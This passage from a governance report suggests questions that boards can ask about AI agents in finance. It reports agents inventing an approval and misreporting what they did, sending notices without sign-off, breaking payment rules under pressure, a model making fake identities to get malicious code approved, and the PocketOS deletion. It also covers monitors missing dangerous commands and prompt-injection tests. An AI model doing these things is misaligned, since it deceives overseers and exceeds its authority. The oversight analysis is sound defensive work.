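The committee should therefore ask for a random sample of runs in which internal audit has compared the agent's report with the log. An answer can be reassuring even if it includes many failures, such as "Audit compared 300 runs. In 19, the agent said it had checked a delivery note but had opened only the first page. The system now holds the payment until the agent has opened every page." If the answer is "The agent completes 99.4% of its tasks", the committee should ask whether the figure comes from the agent's own reports, which would be worrying. Rich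 Isenberg, who moderated McKinsey's discussion, warned that many technology teams consider a system good if it is up and running.

### What have agents changed in the checks on their own work?

An agent that edits a test or invents a record can make a failure look like a success. In a simulated workplace in *Unfinished-Bench*, a model had to file a regulatory return that still lacked the chief financial officer's signature. It added a note saying the officer had approved the return by email, submitted the return with an override, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. Another model sent a public notice to 6,412 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then reported that the notice was still a draft.

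The board should request a list of every test, validation rule and supporting record that agents created, edited or deleted, with the name of the person who approved each change. The company can produce this list from its software and database logs without relying on the agents.

The head of software might say, "Agents changed 212 tests last quarter. Engineers found four changes that made a test easier to pass, and reversed them." That answer is much better than "All our tests pass", which would also be true if the agents had weakened the tests. The board can then ask why an agent can edit the checks on its work at all. The accounts-payable agent needs to read delivery records but not to write them, and removing its permission to write would take less work than auditing every entry.

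### How often do reviewers refuse an approval?

A board cannot tell from a low refusal rate alone whether reviewers are still reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People apparently use their judgement when decisions are large and infrequent. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

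The committee should ask for both the reviewers' refusal rate and the share of planted false proposals they caught. Internal audit can plant these among the genuine proposals. A report that reviewers refused 2% of proposals and caught 45 of the 50 false ones is reassuring. The committee should worry if it hears that reviewers refuse almost nothing because the agent is so accurate, but no one has tested the reviewers.

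A board can then ask what reviewers see before they decide. If they see only the agent's own summary, they cannot catch an agent that misdescribes what it is about to do. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a UK government test in August, in which an Anthropic model created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than directors expect. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of them. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16.

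### What does the agent do when a rule blocks its goal, or an outsider misleads it?

*Unfinished-Bench* contains 97 scenarios in seven invented organisations. In each, the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, so the right response is to stop and report. Lee and colleagues found that the models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared only in an internal document, and in 43.6% when the software running the agent also pressed it to finish. The rate under the same pressure was 8.5% when the user stated the rule in the instructions.

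The agents had usually seen the rule. In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent stopped, but an automated message told it to keep going. After the second message, it noted that a special payment route was for resending payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the rule was in the user's instructions, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six messages.

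Violation rates for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across the models, none of them proprietary, so the averages are a poor guide to how a commercial agent would behave. Performance targets can also put pressure on agents to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found violation rates from 0% to 62.8% among 12 models, mostly at or above 25%, but those models are now at least a year old.

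A company can run its own version of these tests. The committee should request results from cases where the company's rules conflicted with the agent's target, and from invoices with hidden instructions. A good answer would be: "We gave the agent 40 invoices that it could not clear without breaking the two-signature rule, and 40 with hidden instructions. It stopped on 39 of the first group and used the urgent-payment route for the other, so we removed its access to that route. It ignored all the hidden instructions." The answer "Our policy forbids that" is worrying, because the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke policies they had just read. Directors should then ask where the rule is. A rule in the agent's instructions is probably safer than one in the finance manual, and payment software that rejects payments with only one signature is safer than either.

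### What got worse after the last model update?

Managers and vendors naturally report what an update improved, but they can say what got worse only if somebody has compared the old and new versions. Anthropic strengthened its automated check after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The update was an improvement overall, but a customer exposed to one of the newly missed attacks would have been worse off.

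The committee should request the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one did not. A reassuring answer would be, "The vendor changed the model on 14 October. We reran our 300 test invoices, and the new version got two wrong that the old one got right. Both were in Polish, so a clerk now handles those." A worrying answer would be, "We are always on the latest version." The committee should also ask how the company learned of the update. If staff found out because the agent started behaving differently, the vendor either gave no notice or sent it to someone who did not pass it on.

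### When did someone last stop an agent for real?

Stopping an agent on an ordinary working day is a better test than a drill everybody expects. The records should show who ordered the stop, when the agent took its last action, and what it did in between. They should also cover the next few hours, since some software prompts an agent to continue whenever it stops. The software in *Unfinished-Bench* did so up to six times in a run. A manager who pauses the agent but not the software that restarts it may wrongly think the agent has stopped.

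A reassuring answer would be "On Tuesday 17 November the night supervisor saw duplicate payments and cancelled the agent's credentials. It took six minutes, and two more payments went out. We recovered one." This is a good answer even though the other payment was lost, and it is much better than "The vendor's dashboard has a pause button." The committee should then ask how the finance department paid suppliers while the agent was off, because managers will hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its work.

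### Which employees have raised concerns, and what happened next?

Gartner suggests asking what mechanisms employees have for reporting departures from the company's AI principles. Most large companies have such a mechanism, so a board would learn more by asking who last used it. A clerk's complaint about an agent could easily stop with the IT staff, as the password warning at SolarWinds did.

Internal audit should supply the list of concerns, with dates and outcomes, because the manager who sponsored the agent has a reason to leave some out. An encouraging answer might be: "There have been four concerns since June. In one, a purchasing clerk noticed that the agent had recorded deliveries on a Sunday, when the warehouse is closed. We found 11 false entries and took away the agent's permission to record deliveries."

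The answer "None, the staff love it" is worrying if dozens of people work with the agent every day. GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for directors, points out that employees often see AI as a threat to their existence, and that pressure to perform can lead them to use unapproved tools in secret. Both give employees reason to say little to a manager. The committee chair could follow up by meeting one or two clerks without the finance chief present.

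### What a clean sample proves

Several of these answers depend on a sample of runs. As with the manufacturer's test invoices, if a sample of 300 runs shows no failures, a failure rate of about 1% is still plausible. An auditor can find the upper limit on the failure rate p for any sample of n runs without failures by setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, at 5% and solving for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for any large sample the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

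The table gives the limits at 95% confidence, including the limit when the auditor finds one failure.

| Runs sampled | Limit if no run failed | Limit if one run failed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The rule assumes that the auditor chose the runs at random from the whole period, that they fail independently at a steady rate, and that whoever reads the logs spots every failure. If the vendor selected the sample, the board can infer almost nothing from it about the other runs. If the person reading the logs spots only 60% of failures, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7% even after a clean sample of 300 (3 divided by 60% of 300), or about 670 failed payments a year.

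Whether test attempts are independent can matter even more. Anthropic commissioned tests in which the firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models protected by the automated check. None of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at the same scenario are likely to have similar results. If they always had the same result, the firm would in effect have run only 72 tests on each model, and the limit would be about 4%.

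A random sample is also a poor way to study rare actions. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details in 200 of its 40,000 runs, a random sample of 300 runs will include one or two of those changes on average, and more than a fifth of such samples will include none. Internal audit should read all 200 of those runs instead of sampling them.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Planted faults help a company estimate how many real ones its staff missed. Suppose that over a quarter, internal audit plants 100 false proposals, and reviewers catch 60 of them and also report 12 genuine incidents. If they catch genuine incidents at the same rate, there were probably about 20 (12 divided by 0.6), of which about eight went unnoticed.

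This estimate assumes that:

- the planted faults are as hard to spot as the genuine ones
- reviewers do not know which proposals are planted, or when to expect them
- every genuine incident passed in front of a reviewer
- the 12 reports are all genuine and describe different incidents

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because auditors can only plant faults they have thought of. If reviewers catch 30% of genuine incidents, the estimate from 12 reports is 40 incidents. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, it is 88. Even if the catch rate is exactly 60%, chance alone means that 12 reports would be consistent with anything from about 14 to 29 incidents. The committee should treat 20 as a rough estimate, but it is more useful than 12, which is only the number reported.

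The test itself must do no harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers changed only the text on the screen, so nothing ran when someone approved the dangerous command. The manufacturer could do the same with fake payment proposals. It should tell the head of security in advance, so that a reviewer who raises the alarm does not shut down the finance department.

### Would the questions have exposed the weakness at PocketOS?

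Boards can also try their questions on other companies' failures. After another company's faulty software update caused a global outage in 2024, Guy Gecht, Logitech's board chair, asked two boards how they could avoid the same thing. Gecht told McKinsey's panel that the question led to a review of their crisis plans. Directors should look for later accounts of an incident as well as the first reports. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, but the cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

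The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 suits this exercise because both PocketOS and Railway published detailed accounts of it. The table shows what a board would probably have learned by asking the most relevant questions a week before the deletion.

| Question | What PocketOS could have found | Would it have exposed the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions can nobody undo? | Railway's programming interface deleted data immediately and permanently | Yes |
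| Would the agent's credentials also let it delete the backups? | They were in the same storage volume as the data, and the latest other copy was three months old | Yes |
| How often do reviewers refuse an approval? | Nobody had to approve a deletion | Yes, in part |
| What does the agent do when a rule blocks its goal? | In a test with a faulty credential, it might have searched for another one | Perhaps |
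| When did an agent last exceed its authority? | No earlier case at PocketOS is public | Probably not |
| When did someone last stop an agent? | The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react | No |

The question about irreversible actions is the most useful, because Railway had already published the answer. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a storage volume in the same way and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quotes the documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

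A manager at PocketOS could still have given a sincere but wrong answer, because the company misunderstood its own token's permissions. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to list every credential on the machines the agent could read and try each one on a copy of the system. Crane writes that if the company had known what the token could do, "we would never have stored it", so the right answer would probably have led the company to fix the problem.

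The exercise benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to choose the best question after reading how an incident happened. Another question would work better for a different failure. For example, asking about irreversible actions would not have revealed an agent that was inventing delivery records.

### What questioning cannot do

Managers decide most of what directors hear. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) notes that boards meet only periodically and rely heavily on information that others present to them. A finance chief who championed the agent may describe a false delivery record as a "data quality issue" without lying. The committee can reduce this risk by getting some of its answers from internal audit, the head of security and the staff who use the agent, and by looking into any differences.

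Managers will also prepare for questions they expect. If the committee asks every November when an agent was last stopped, somebody will stop one in October to have a recent example. The committee could choose three of the nine questions for each meeting and announce them only a day or two ahead, which leaves managers time to find the records. It should also avoid linking bonuses to the number of reported incidents. If the finance chief loses money for each one, the number will probably fall whether or not the agent improves.

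Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested, so a company should compare its test results with the logs of ordinary work.

No published study appears to show that questions from a board reduce incidents involving AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns financial returns. *The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set* (Sneider, 2026) cites a survey of 772 directors and executives by Protiviti and BoardProspects, in which 63% of organisations with a high return on AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with a low return. Boards may discuss AI more when it is already succeeding, and the survey did not measure whether the agents were safe. To test whether questions reduce incidents, researchers would have to follow similar companies whose boards ask different questions and count incidents in the same way at each. This would be difficult because a board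 that asks better questions will probably hear about more incidents at first.
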